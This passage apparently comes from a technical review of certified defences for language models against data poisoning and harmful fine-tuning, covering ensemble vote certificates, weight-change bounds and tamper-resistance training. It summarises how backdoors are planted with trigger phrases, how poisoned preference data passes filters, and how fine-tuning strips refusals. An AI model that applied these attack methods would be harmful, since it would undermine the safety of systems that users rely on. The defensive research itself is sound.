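A reply that opens with "To clean the counter" instead of "You should clean the counter" breaks stability but does no harm. A reply that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia breaks validity, provided someone has listed that sentence as harmful. Stability matters more when details must be exact, such as the quantity of a chemical.

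### The cheapest way to elect a chosen token

The existing vote certificate covers the stability of a single token. For validity, Ghitu and Wicker introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation, which computes the fewest changed examples that could make a particular token win. It also assumes that one changed example gives the attacker full control of one shard's model, and therefore of one vote.

Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request, and an attacker wants that word to be "Sure". The attacker can change the fewest votes by repeatedly switching one from the current leading rival to "Sure".

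| Changed examples | "I" | "Sorry" | "As" | "Sure" (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

Six changes is the minimum needed for "Sure" to win outright. Five changes give "Sure" at most six votes, so every rival would have to fall to five or fewer. That would require taking seven votes, four from "I" and three from "Sorry". If the tie rule favours "Sure", five changes are enough, because they can produce a three-way tie.

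The stability certificate gives a radius of zero for the same votes, since one change could put "Sorry" ahead of "I". Both words open a refusal, so that change would not matter.

Ghitu and Wicker print the same formula for the minimum budget and for the target's final number of votes. These are equal only if the target starts with no votes. If some shards already vote for the target, the printed formula can overstate the budget. Counting the votes moved, as in the table, avoids this error.

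### Sequences, phrases and conversations

To certify a sequence, the models generate it together, one token at a time. They vote on the first token, each adds the winner to its context, and they vote on the second. If a poisoning budget is too small to change the first token, the poisoned ensemble votes on the second in the same context as the clean one, so the second token's vote count is still valid. The same argument applies to each later token. A sequence is therefore stable up to the smallest radius among its tokens. For example, if three tokens have radii of 12, 9 and 15, the sequence has a radius of 9.

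The method feeds the models the opening words of a listed harmful sentence and computes how many changes would make the sentence's next token win. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest radius, which is more cautious than necessary for a complete sentence. An attacker must win every vote to produce the whole sentence, so the largest radius is also a valid guarantee. If the radii are 12, 9 and 15, for example, 15 changes cannot produce the full sentence.

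Writing in step is slow because every model has to wait for the others at each token. Each model can instead write a phrase of several tokens alone, and the ensemble then votes on whole phrases. Longer phrases require fewer votes, but the models agree on them less often. If each model independently had a 95% chance of writing the most common token at every step, 77% would agree on a phrase of five tokens and 36% on one of 20. In tests with five-token phrases, later phrases were often more robust than earlier ones, because the models ended up writing the same stock refusals.

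An attacker who wants to mislead a user in a conversation has to make the model give the false answer in every turn with a single budget of changes, even when the user asks "Are you sure?" Ghitu and Wicker use an integer program to compute how many replies one set of changes could affect at once. Their experiments apply it to batches of 100 separate prompts, not to conversations, where each answer becomes part of the next prompt.

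### Certified tool calls

Their largest experiment concerns tool calls, in which a model uses other software to do something, such as transfer money. They took 50,000 examples involving 150 common tools, split them into 500 shards of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on each shard. They used low-rank adaptation at rank 8. They counted every valid call other than the ensemble's own as harmful, which makes the task close to ordinary classification.

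| | No fine-tuning | All layers adapted | Last three layers adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool | 40% | 67% | 54% |
| Median certified radius | none | 249 | 163 |
| Time per answer on one graphics processor | 0.3 s | 150 s | about 25 s |

A radius of 249 is 0.5% of the data, the maximum of $1/(2m)$ for shards of $m = 100$ examples, so the votes on the median prompt must have been almost unanimous. Since altering an example can count as two changes, that radius may cover only 124 altered examples.

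The radius applies to the ensemble's decision whether or not it is correct. At least half of the prompts have a radius of 249 or more, and 67% of the decisions are correct. These figures guarantee only that at least 17% of the decisions are correct and also have a radius of 249 or more.

The 150 seconds come from running 500 models one after another. Running them in parallel on enough processors would bring the delay back to 0.3 seconds but would not reduce the total computation. Adapting only the last three layers does reduce it, because all 500 models then share the first 13, but it also lowers both accuracy and robustness.

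### Certified preference training

Developers often train a model on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses such pairs to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Ghitu and Wicker split Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a collection of pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, into 20 shards and trained three small language models on each shard with DPO.

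The validity test used the helpful but potentially unsafe response from each pair as the harmful output. The table shows the share of prompts with a certificate for the first token, which often determines whether a model refuses.

| Model | Changed examples | Stable, plain voting | Stable, run-off voting | Harmful token ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 5 | 70.2% | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 9 | 45.5% | 62.0% | 54.8% |
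| Gemma2-2B | 5 | 45.2% | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Gemma2-2B | 9 | 9.6% | 42.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5 | 67.4% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 9 | 22.5% | 53.9% | 38.6% |

Nine changes is close to the limit for 20 shards, so plain voting certifies a token at that budget only if practically every model chooses it. Run-off voting, the two-round method of Rezaei and colleagues, does much better, and at nine changes it even beats the validity certificate. Certifying that a harmless token cannot change also guarantees that it cannot become the harmful one, so run-off voting would be a good basis for validity certificates too.

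The guarantees weaken quickly as the reply gets longer. With run-off voting, Gemma2-2B's certificates covered an average of 8.3 tokens against one changed example and 0.8 against nine.

Considering prompts in batches improved plain voting's stability figures modestly. The reported gains for validity are far larger, and they look wrong. At nine changes, Gemma2-2B's figure rises from 26.2% for single prompts to 95.5% for batches. The single-prompt results imply that eight or fewer changes could force the harmful first token on 34% of prompts. An attacker who corrupted nine of the 20 shards at random would succeed on each of those prompts more than half the time. Some choice of nine shards must therefore succeed on at least 17% of all prompts, so no valid guarantee could exceed 83%. The integer program as printed lets the attacker use only shards that already vote for the harmful token, the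 reverse of what the accompanying proof describes. If the code did the same, that would explain the figures.

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked the ensembles. They poisoned about 10% of the preference pairs so that the question "What do you think?" would make a model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The test sampled responses with fairly high randomness. The attack raised OLMo-1B's mentions of Tesla by 48.9 percentage points when one model trained on all the data, but by only 5.7 points in the ensemble. This much poisoning is far beyond the certified budget, since the poisoned pairs would reach every shard. The ensemble's smaller increase may be partly due to weaker training, because each shard's model trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000.

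### Other guarantees for preference data

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, 2024) had already proved that a learner can find a nearly optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) from preference data when an attacker corrupts a fraction of the pairs. The proofs assume the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses differential privacy to certify single actions and a minimum expected total reward for models that learn from a fixed record of past actions and rewards.

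*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses DPO for models whose log-probabilities are linear in the weights apart from a normalising term. Reversing the preference in a pair changes that pair's gradient by exactly $\beta v$, where $v$ is the difference between the features of the two responses and $\beta$ is a fixed setting. This change does not depend on the current weights, so a defender can calculate before training how much damage each reversal could do. One of the paper's defences drops the $K$ pairs with the largest possible effect, where $K$ is the assumed number of reversals.

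They then bound the distance between the weights learned from attacked data and those learned from clean data by $\Delta/\mu$, where $\Delta$ limits the error in the gradient and $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss curves. In their main experiment, the attacker reverses 48,000 of 160,000 pairs, and the model has 384 weights. Even if the data were spread evenly over all 384 features, the bound on the distance would be at least 329. The corresponding bound on KL divergence, a measure of how much the models' probabilities differ, would be above 50,000.

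The measured divergence was 0.018 when the attacker reversed the most influential pairs, compared with 0.155 for ordinary DPO. The defence worked well against that attack, but the proof gives no useful guarantee at this budget. Even a tight bound of this kind would limit only the model's overall drift, without certifying any particular answer.

#### Attackers who watch the model learn

All these certificates assume that the attacker corrupts the data before training begins. A service that keeps learning from its users faces attackers who can see the effect of one bad rating before they choose the next. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives certificates against such attackers. At each step, the learner receives an attacker's example with fixed probability $\epsilon$ and an honest one otherwise.

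Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the harm done by weights $\theta$, and let $\theta'$ be the weights after the next update. For any function $\lambda$ that the defender chooses, the long-run average harm is at most

$$\max_{\theta,\, z} \left\{ \ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(\theta')\right] - \lambda(\theta) \right\},$$

where $z$ is the attacker's example. The bound works because, over many steps, each $\lambda(\theta')$ cancels the $\lambda(\theta)$ of the step after it.

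Suppose a single weight follows $w' = (1-\eta)w + \eta z$, where $z$ is the value of the current training example. Honest examples have an average value of 0. An attacker supplies 5% of the examples and can choose any value up to 1. The harm is $w$. With $\lambda(w) = w/\eta$, everything in the braces cancels except 0.05 times the attacker's value, so the weight's long-run average cannot exceed 0.05, however the attacker adapts.

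Finding a good $\lambda$ for a real network is much harder. Bose and colleagues do it for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, and leave deep networks to future work. Their closest case to a language model is a linear reward model, which uses features already computed by BERT, an older language model, to predict how people will rate a response. The certificate limits the reward model's error, but not the behaviour of a language model later trained on its scores.

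Some training methods use no external preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of group relative policy optimization, which scores a model's own outputs with fixed rules. A budget of corrupted preference labels does not apply to this method.

### What the budget leaves out

In the experiments of Ghitu and Wicker, every shard's model starts from the same base model, and the budget covers only the fine-tuning data. If the base model already contained a backdoor, all 500 copies could vote for the attacker's tool call, and that call would have a certified radius of 249. Covering the pre-training data too would require pre-training a separate model on each shard. Souly and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor. To withstand that many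 insertions, a developer would need about 500 separately pre-trained models.

A budget that counts poisoned examples also works poorly when an entire source is hostile. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) consider a company that buys data from several suppliers, any of which may have corrupted everything it delivers. Using one shard per supplier would make the budget a count of suppliers, but with four suppliers the vote could then tolerate only one bad one.

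Another weakness of validity is that someone has to list the harmful outputs as exact strings. Ruling out "mix bleach with ammonia" does not rule out "combine ammonia and bleach". Stability needs no list, but it also rules out harmless rewording.

Random sampling also complicates the guarantee. The definitions assume that each model's training data determines its vote, but the certification experiments with preference data sampled tokens with a little randomness. Fixing every model's random seed makes the definitions apply, but only to the outputs sampled with those seeds. A probabilistic guarantee is still possible. If the certificate holds for 95% of seeds, an attacker within the budget can cause the harmful output on at most the other 5%.

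### Sampling only what several models would write

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a guarantee that includes random sampling and needs no list of harmful strings. Their algorithm takes $S$ models, of which it assumes at least $s$ to be safe, without knowing which. It draws a reply from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities the models give this reply}}{\text{average of all } S \text{ probabilities}}.$$

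If three models assign probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.9 to a reply, and $s = 2$, the algorithm accepts it about 6% of the time. If all three assign it 0.02, the algorithm always accepts it. After $R$ rejected draws, the algorithm gives no answer.

For any set of unsafe replies, the probability of producing one is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models. Kalai and colleagues do not apply this to poisoned shards, but the extension is simple. If an attacker changes $k$ examples, at least $S - k$ of the models stay as they were. Setting $s = S - k$ gives

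$$\Pr[\text{unsafe reply}] \;\le\; \frac{R\,S}{S-k}\,\bar{r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average probability of an unsafe reply for the models trained on clean data. With 20 shards, five changes, $R = 10$ and $\bar{r}$ of one in 100,000, the limit is about one in 7,500. The developer would still need evidence for $\bar{r}$, and one prompt that makes every model misbehave would defeat the method.

The algorithm also often fails to answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long reply. When Narang and colleagues tried the algorithm on two models that each began their replies with a different word, it answered none of the 64 requests.

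Their own method fine-tunes one model per data source and checks for agreement among the models at each token. One version scores each possible next token by the lowest probability any model gives it. A fresh copy of the base model, the student, is then trained on text generated with this rule. In the test with different opening words, the data from both sources also trained the models to end with a joke. The student kept the joke marker in 94% of its replies and used neither opening word in 320 attempts.

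The student answers alone, so the ensemble doesn't have to run for every reply. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes PATE, an earlier privacy method that also trains a student from the noisy votes of models trained on separate shards. Narang and colleagues give no certificate for their student. As with a single model trained on an ensemble's labels, a vote certificate would carry over to the student only if it covered every token of the student's training text. Gemma2-2B's certificates covered only about the first eight tokens on average, even against a single changed example.

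## How far limited fine-tuning can move a large model, and what can change within that distance

Vote certificates protect an ensemble against a few bad examples, but statement (c) concerns a single model and a fine-tuner who picks all the data. Proving it therefore requires a region of weights that contains every checkpoint the run could produce. The size of that region depends heavily on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

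### Plain gradient descent

If plain gradient descent clips each batch gradient to length at most $g$, the full weight vector moves a distance of at most $g$ times the sum of the learning rates. The run in the first section takes a thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 with $g = 1$, so its weight vector moves at most 0.01, regardless of the number of weights or the training data.

Momentum and weight decay, two common additions, change this limit. Momentum adds a fading sum of past gradients to each step, which can raise the limit tenfold at the usual fading factor of 0.9. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step. With a decay setting of 0.01, the thousand steps shrink the weights by only 0.01%, but for 7 billion weights with a typical size of 0.02, that is a distance of 0.17. Because the shrinkage doesn't depend on the data, a certificate can use a ball centred on the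 shrunken checkpoint and keep the radius of 0.01.

An existing certificate almost covers a ball this small. For Qwen2.5-7B, the smoothing bound kept the average safety score of noisy copies above 0.5 for weight changes of up to about 0.0038. A run of 380 steps under the limits above cannot move the weights farther than that, so a weak version of (c) holds for that average, whatever the dataset. But such a short run could teach the model almost nothing. One epoch of ordinary instruction training moved the same model by at least 38, which is 10,000 times as far.

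### Adam

Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam scales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradients. If $g_t$ is the gradient for one weight at step $t$, it keeps two running averages,

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,$$

and moves the weight by $\alpha\,\hat m_t / (\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon)$. The hats stand for a correction that makes up for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

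If the gradient never changes, the ratio is 1 and the weight moves by $\alpha$ at every step, so a thousand steps at $\alpha = 0.00001$ would move it by 0.01. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, puts Adam's typical step at about $\alpha$.

A proof has to cover the worst case, and the ratio can exceed 1. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, one nonzero gradient after a long stretch of zeros gives a ratio of $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 3.2. Gradients that grow by 11% at every step are worse still. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the limit for any sequence of gradients:

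$$\frac{|m_t|}{\sqrt{v_t}} \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)\left(1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2\right)}} \;\approx\; 7.3.$$

So a thousand steps can move a weight by at most 0.073. Adam's bias correction makes the limit on each step smaller early in the run, and adding up these limits gives a tighter total of about 0.042. The limit holds without gradient clipping because Adam divides out the gradient's scale.

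Because this bound applies to each weight separately, it allows a large total change. If 7 billion weights each move by 0.01, the total distance is $0.01 \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9}$, or about 840. If each moves by 0.042, it is about 3,500. A vector of 7 billion weights with a typical size of 0.02 has a length of only about 1,700, so the bound allows models that have almost nothing in common with the original.

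Rounding could shrink the box, because the 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant bits and any update smaller than 1/512 of a weight's magnitude rounds away. Shiromani calculated that when training stores the weights only in this format, 99% of the weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B never move at a learning rate of 0.0000005, and 36–46% never move at 0.00005. Those shares assume typical steps. A proof that allows for steps 7.3 times as large can treat a weight as frozen only if its magnitude exceeds about 3,700 times the learning rate. That threshold is 0.037 at a learning rate of 0.00001, which most weights fall below, and 0.0019 at 0.0000005, which most weights exceed. A company that runs fine-tuning on its own servers could enforce bfloat16-only storage, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can train a more precise copy.

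### Why a rank limit does not help

A limit on the rank $r$ of a low-rank update $BA$ does not limit its size, since multiplying $B$ by 1,000 leaves the rank the same. A limit on the training run does. $B$ usually starts at zero and $A$ at small random values. If the entries of $A$ start no larger than $a_0$, and training moves every entry of both matrices by at most $c$, then no entry of $BA$ exceeds

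$$r\,c\,(a_0 + c).$$

With $r = 8$, $a_0 = 0.02$ and $c = 0.01$, this limit is 0.0024, about a quarter of the limit for full fine-tuning with the same learning rate and number of steps. At rank 64 it is 0.019, nearly twice the full fine-tuning limit. Because both matrices move, the limit grows faster than the learning rate. Raising the rate tenfold at rank 8 multiplies the limit by 40, compared with 10 for full fine-tuning.

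### How far real fine-tuning moves the weights

In practice, low-rank adaptation moves a model less than full fine-tuning, but the difference varies. In a reinforcement-learning experiment in *What Broke & Why* (2026), it moved the weights about one-seventh as far and left the token input and output layers unchanged. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured a gap of about 3,000-fold after one step on a model with half a billion weights, and about 1,400-fold after 16 steps. Because $B$ starts at zero, the first few steps barely change the model, which may explain the wide gap in such a short run.

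Shiromani measured full training stages of released models. The table gives each distance as a share of the length of the weight vector.

| Training stage | Distance moved | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| A long stretch of pre-training | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.01–0.1% | 378–22,570 |

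If a model's 7 billion weights formed a vector of length 1,700, supervised fine-tuning would move it by about 260 and preference training by between 0.2 and 2. Even 0.2 is roughly 50 times the distance covered by the smoothing certificate for Qwen2.5-7B.

Leverage is the ratio of an update's effect on a model's outputs to the average effect of random changes of the same length. The effect is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change. For a small change $\Delta$, it is about $\frac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Leverage is close to 1 for pre-training, so by this local measure even a long stretch of pre-training shifts the outputs about as much as a random change of the same length. One preference-training update had a leverage of 22,570. Since the effect grows with the square of the distance, a random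 change would have to be about 150 times as long to match it. A developer who estimates a safe distance by adding random noise could therefore overestimate it by a factor of 150 or more. Shiromani measured leverage on ordinary text, and the figures for refusals could differ.

Real updates do not fit well into low-rank regions either. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found that 97% of the possible directions in a supervised update to Qwen2.5-0.5B had at least 1% of the strength of the strongest one, compared with 99.6% for pure noise. The strongest direction accounted for 4.2% of the update's squared length (versus 0.6% for noise), but it took 54% of the directions to make up 90%. A rule that allowed only rank-8 changes would exclude this kind of fine-tuning.

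Checking the rank of the weights themselves is no better as a safety test. Altaf made a random change to the weights as large as a real update. Their effective rank stayed almost the same, but accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 60% to 5%.

Sparsity also describes the weight changes from fine-tuning poorly. In *TopoTuner* (2026), full fine-tuning changed 8–35% of the weights in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights by more than 0.000001. That is between 0.7 and 2.6 billion weights, whereas Shang and colleagues' least compute-intensive proof of limited change allowed for 100. Rounding may explain many of the unchanged weights. When Altaf kept the weights in 32-bit precision, at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same.

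### Known harmful updates limit every certificate

Suppose somebody finds a checkpoint $\theta'$ that violates the property. Any region that contains $\theta'$ then makes statement (a) false, and a sound method never certifies a false statement. For balls around the original checkpoint, this means

$$\text{certified radius} \;<\; \|\theta' - \theta_0\|.$$

Better bounds and more computing power cannot raise this ceiling. More searching can lower it, for instance by testing checkpoints along the straight line from $\theta_0$ to $\theta'$, since the first violation may be much closer to $\theta_0$.

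For example, the ten-step harmful run moved Qwen2.5-7B by 27, so no sound method can certify that the model refuses harmful requests throughout a ball of radius 27 around its original weights. Spread evenly, that distance is a change of about 0.0003 per weight, while the box for the thousand-step Adam run lets each weight change by at least 0.01.

Evans and Tanner trained an image classifier with a backdoor meant to stay hidden until somebody pruned the network. For one triggered image, they estimated that the safe distance was at least about 0.003, and pruning flipped the answer at a distance of 0.091. If the estimate is sound, the true safe distance lies between those two numbers. They hid a similar backdoor in the language model Phi-2, which gave the attacker's answer to 32% of triggered questions before pruning and 99.3% after they pruned a fifth of its weights.

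The ceiling is not strict. A box with narrow intervals for a few sensitive weights might exclude $\theta'$ while still allowing large changes to other weights. Smoothing certifies an average over noisy copies, so a harmful checkpoint contradicts a smoothing certificate only if its noisy copies are also harmful. However, if the harmful run stayed within the permitted limits, its result is in the reachable set, and (c) is false whatever the region's shape.

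### Safety training undone by fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that training on ten harmful examples could make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still cites this as the basic demonstration. Models have improved greatly since then, but the open ones that researchers have tested still have this weakness. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on ten synthetic examples degraded refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the internal signals associated with refusal weakened steadily during training.

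Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *TamperBench*, trying nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Most of the attacks changed the weights, but one altered the model's internal values instead. For every pair of model and attack, they searched over 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

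The worst attack scored above 0.74 on all 21 models. Extra post-training seemed to have opposite effects on the resistance of Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, so it is not a dependable protection. Fine-tuning on data that imitates jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, was usually the most damaging.

The limit on lost ability matters for judging practical danger, because a broken model that complies with every request isn't much use to a criminal. But a certificate for refusal would have to cover broken models too, so the limit doesn't affect it.

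For refusal, (c) is therefore false under any limits loose enough to allow such runs. A developer could choose tighter limits, and the 380-step run of clipped gradient descent is one extreme. But nobody has yet shown limits that exclude the harmful runs and still allow useful learning.

### Poisoned examples and certified budgets

The conditions for statement (b) are easier because the attacker controls only part of the data. Here, the number of poisoned examples used in reported attacks can be compared with the number that certificates cover.

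The best-known count comes from Souly and colleagues (2025), who needed roughly 250 documents to plant a backdoor during pre-training in models of very different sizes. Not every kind of poisoning needs such a near-constant number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used short answers to ordinary instructions to pass on a hidden fondness for a person, country or religion. Success in their tests depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than the number. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

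Their main datasets were entirely poisoned, so the results are weak evidence about small budgets, but they are more informative about filtering. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that act on the data, including a filter model given exact details of how the attack worked and another model that reworded every answer. None stopped the attack consistently. A detector trained on poisoned samples identified their source only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. After training on 20,000 filtered examples, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 96% of answers to questions on the subject and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 74%, while models trained on clean data never did.

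This also matters for (c). If a company weakened "every dataset" to "every dataset that passes our filter", the statement would still be false for a property such as political neutrality, because the filters tested here would not exclude all the harmful runs.

Attackers can also split their poison between training stages. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* used 24,500 examples for supervised fine-tuning, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse. Corrupting 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. Preference training on clean data then reduced that rate to nearly zero, but the backdoor remained, so testing only the first attack would give false reassurance. With about 22 corrupted refusals in the first stage and at most 1% of preference pairs reversed in the second, the success rate approached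 100%. Without poison in the first stage, an attacker needed to reverse 2% of the pairs. When the second stage used a reward model and reinforcement learning instead, reversing even 5% of its preference data had little effect alone, but it reactivated a backdoor left by the first stage.

A certificate for the second stage assumes a fixed starting checkpoint, so it doesn't cover poisoning in the first stage. Adding a separate certificate for the first stage isn't enough, because the second-stage certificate would have to hold for every starting checkpoint that the first attack could produce.

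| Result | System | Behaviour | Changed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, Ghitu and Wicker | vote of 500 copies of a 1-billion-weight model | choice of software tool, median prompt | 249 of 50,000 |
| Attack, Souly and colleagues | single models, up to 13 billion weights | backdoor planted in pre-training | about 250 documents |
| Attack, *Sequential Data Poisoning* | single models, 1.7 to 8 billion weights | compliance after a trigger, before preference training | 90 of 24,500 |
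| Attack, Draganov and colleagues | single model, 12 billion weights | naming a chosen favourite in over half of answers | 5,000 of 5,000 |

The first two rows have similar numbers but aren't directly comparable, because the certificate covers fine-tuning data and the attack used pre-training data. The third row allows a fairer comparison. If Ghitu and Wicker's method split those 24,500 examples into shards of 100, it would have 245 models and could certify at most 122 changes. A corrupted example can count as two changes, so the guarantee would cover at most 61 corrupted examples, fewer than the 90 used in the attack.

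The attack might still not change the outcome of the vote. The 90 corrupted examples would fall in at most 90 of the 245 shards, and losing 90 genuine refusals from other shards would probably do little harm. But the certificate must cover the case where each loss gives the attacker control of another model. On this comparison, the certified budgets are smaller than those used in known attacks on single models, but not hopelessly so.

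### Training a model to resist

A harmful update limits what can be certified only for the model it was found on. A developer could train a different model whose nearest harmful update is farther away, which would raise the maximum distance a certificate could cover. Several groups have tried to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning, though they aimed to keep the models safe in practice rather than to prove a guarantee.

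*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, from June 2026, introduces a method called PATCHER. It simulates a harmful fine-tuning run of 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the model on safe answers with the loss

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta + \delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta),$$

so that the model gives safe answers both as it stands and after the harmful change. The same $\delta$ serves for 1,000 training steps before the method simulates a new attack, and the cycle repeats 15 times. Reusing $\delta$ is what makes long simulated attacks affordable. Training takes 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times with the two stages running in parallel.

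The test attack trained all the weights on maths problems with harmful examples mixed in. The table shows the share of harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark that each model then fulfilled.

| Model | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2% | 33.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 90.7% | 56.4% |

Longer simulated attacks helped a great deal up to 300 steps and less after that. But much of the measured gain depends on which model judges the answers. Averaged over three benchmarks, PATCHER cut the attack success rate on the smallest model by 59% with the original judge, a Qwen model, and by between 22% and 27% with four other language models as judges. PATCHER ranked best among the compared methods under all five judges.

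Changing the attack also reduced the protection. When the harmful examples came from another source, the smallest model still fulfilled 71.4% of requests, compared with 76.1% after ordinary safety training. The attack's overall success rate ranged from 4% to 45% depending on the optimiser, and a higher learning rate with low-rank adaptation raised it above 60%. For a property such as "fulfils at most 10% of these requests", every run that ends above 10% is a counterexample, so the ceiling remains within the range of ordinary fine-tuning.

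PATCHER comes with two theorems, but they concern the training signal. The first one compares the gradient that PATCHER uses with the one it would ideally use to prepare for an attack of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps. If the simulated attack has $T_{\text{train}}$ steps, the relative error is at most about

$$\eta\left(M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how sharply the harmful and safe losses curve, and $G$ limits the ratio of their gradients. Longer simulated attacks shrink the second term. Even an error of zero would not imply that the trained model is safe at any particular distance, and the training visits only a handful of harmful changes, leaving everything between them unchecked.

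A model that barely responds to small weight changes may also be harder to adapt for good purposes. After ordinary low-rank fine-tuning, PATCHER's model reached 16.6% accuracy on maths problems at rank 32 and 20.0% at rank 128, compared with 29.6% after full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights.

Earlier defences have done poorly in independent tests. Hossain and colleagues included five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct among their 21 models, using weights released by the defences' developers, and all five scored above 0.74 under the worst attack. They also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best defences resisted several hundred. In the PATCHER experiments, a defence called TAR did worse than ordinary safety training on the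 smallest model, which fulfilled 91.2% of requests with TAR, although TAR ran there with a reduced training budget.

Tests of combined defences have been inconclusive so far. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) merged two earlier methods, Vaccine and Booster. After an attack on Llama-2-7B, the combination produced the least harmful text, but Booster alone kept the highest refusal rate, at 50%. As they point out, they used only ten prompts and one run per setting. Five refusals out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 19% to 81%.

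### How large a transformer sound bounds can handle

A resistant model would still need a proof that works for a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Size is not the main obstacle. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) computed linear bounds for a network with about a billion weights by spreading the work over two graphics processors, each of which needed 13.5 GB of memory.

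That network had a single hidden layer, and deeper networks were much harder to handle. One method saves memory by using interval bounds for some intermediate values. In networks 256 units wide, with inputs that could vary by 0.02, this loosened the final bounds by about 4 to 6 in a model with two pairs of split layers, and by more than 700 in one with three. The other method saved less memory but kept the bounds exactly as tight as on a single processor. It also completed a proof for a large ResNet image classifier. In all these tests the weights stayed fixed and only the inputs varied.

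Transformers add a difficulty of their own. To decide how much position $i$ should draw on position $j$, an attention layer computes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

and turns the scores into shares with an exponential function. Even with fixed weights, this multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If the weights vary as well, it multiplies four unknowns.

Published certificates for transformers therefore deal with small models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) certifies how individual attention heads in BERT-tiny, a model with two layers and about 4 million weights, behave on groups of paraphrased sentences. It too keeps the weights fixed. When the inputs could vary within a simple ball of radius 0.002, the bounds were too loose to tell two heads apart, but a region shaped to fit the paraphrases gave bounds that distinguished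 them. The paper also describes what would be needed to extend the method to GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million weights.

Any method would fail at the first attention layer if the weights could vary over the Adam box. Take a layer with 4,096 incoming values of size 1 and heads with $d = 128$. If each weight can move by 0.01, every entry of $W_Q x_i$ and $W_K x_j$ can shift by about 41, and the score can change by roughly 19,000. When one position's score leads another's by just 10, it draws nearly all the attention between the two. The box therefore contains models that attend to any chosen position, and tightening the bounds will not remove them. Real training may also produce such models, because Adam tends to keep the sign of each gradient and discard its size, which leads to this pattern of weight changes when one example dominates the training.

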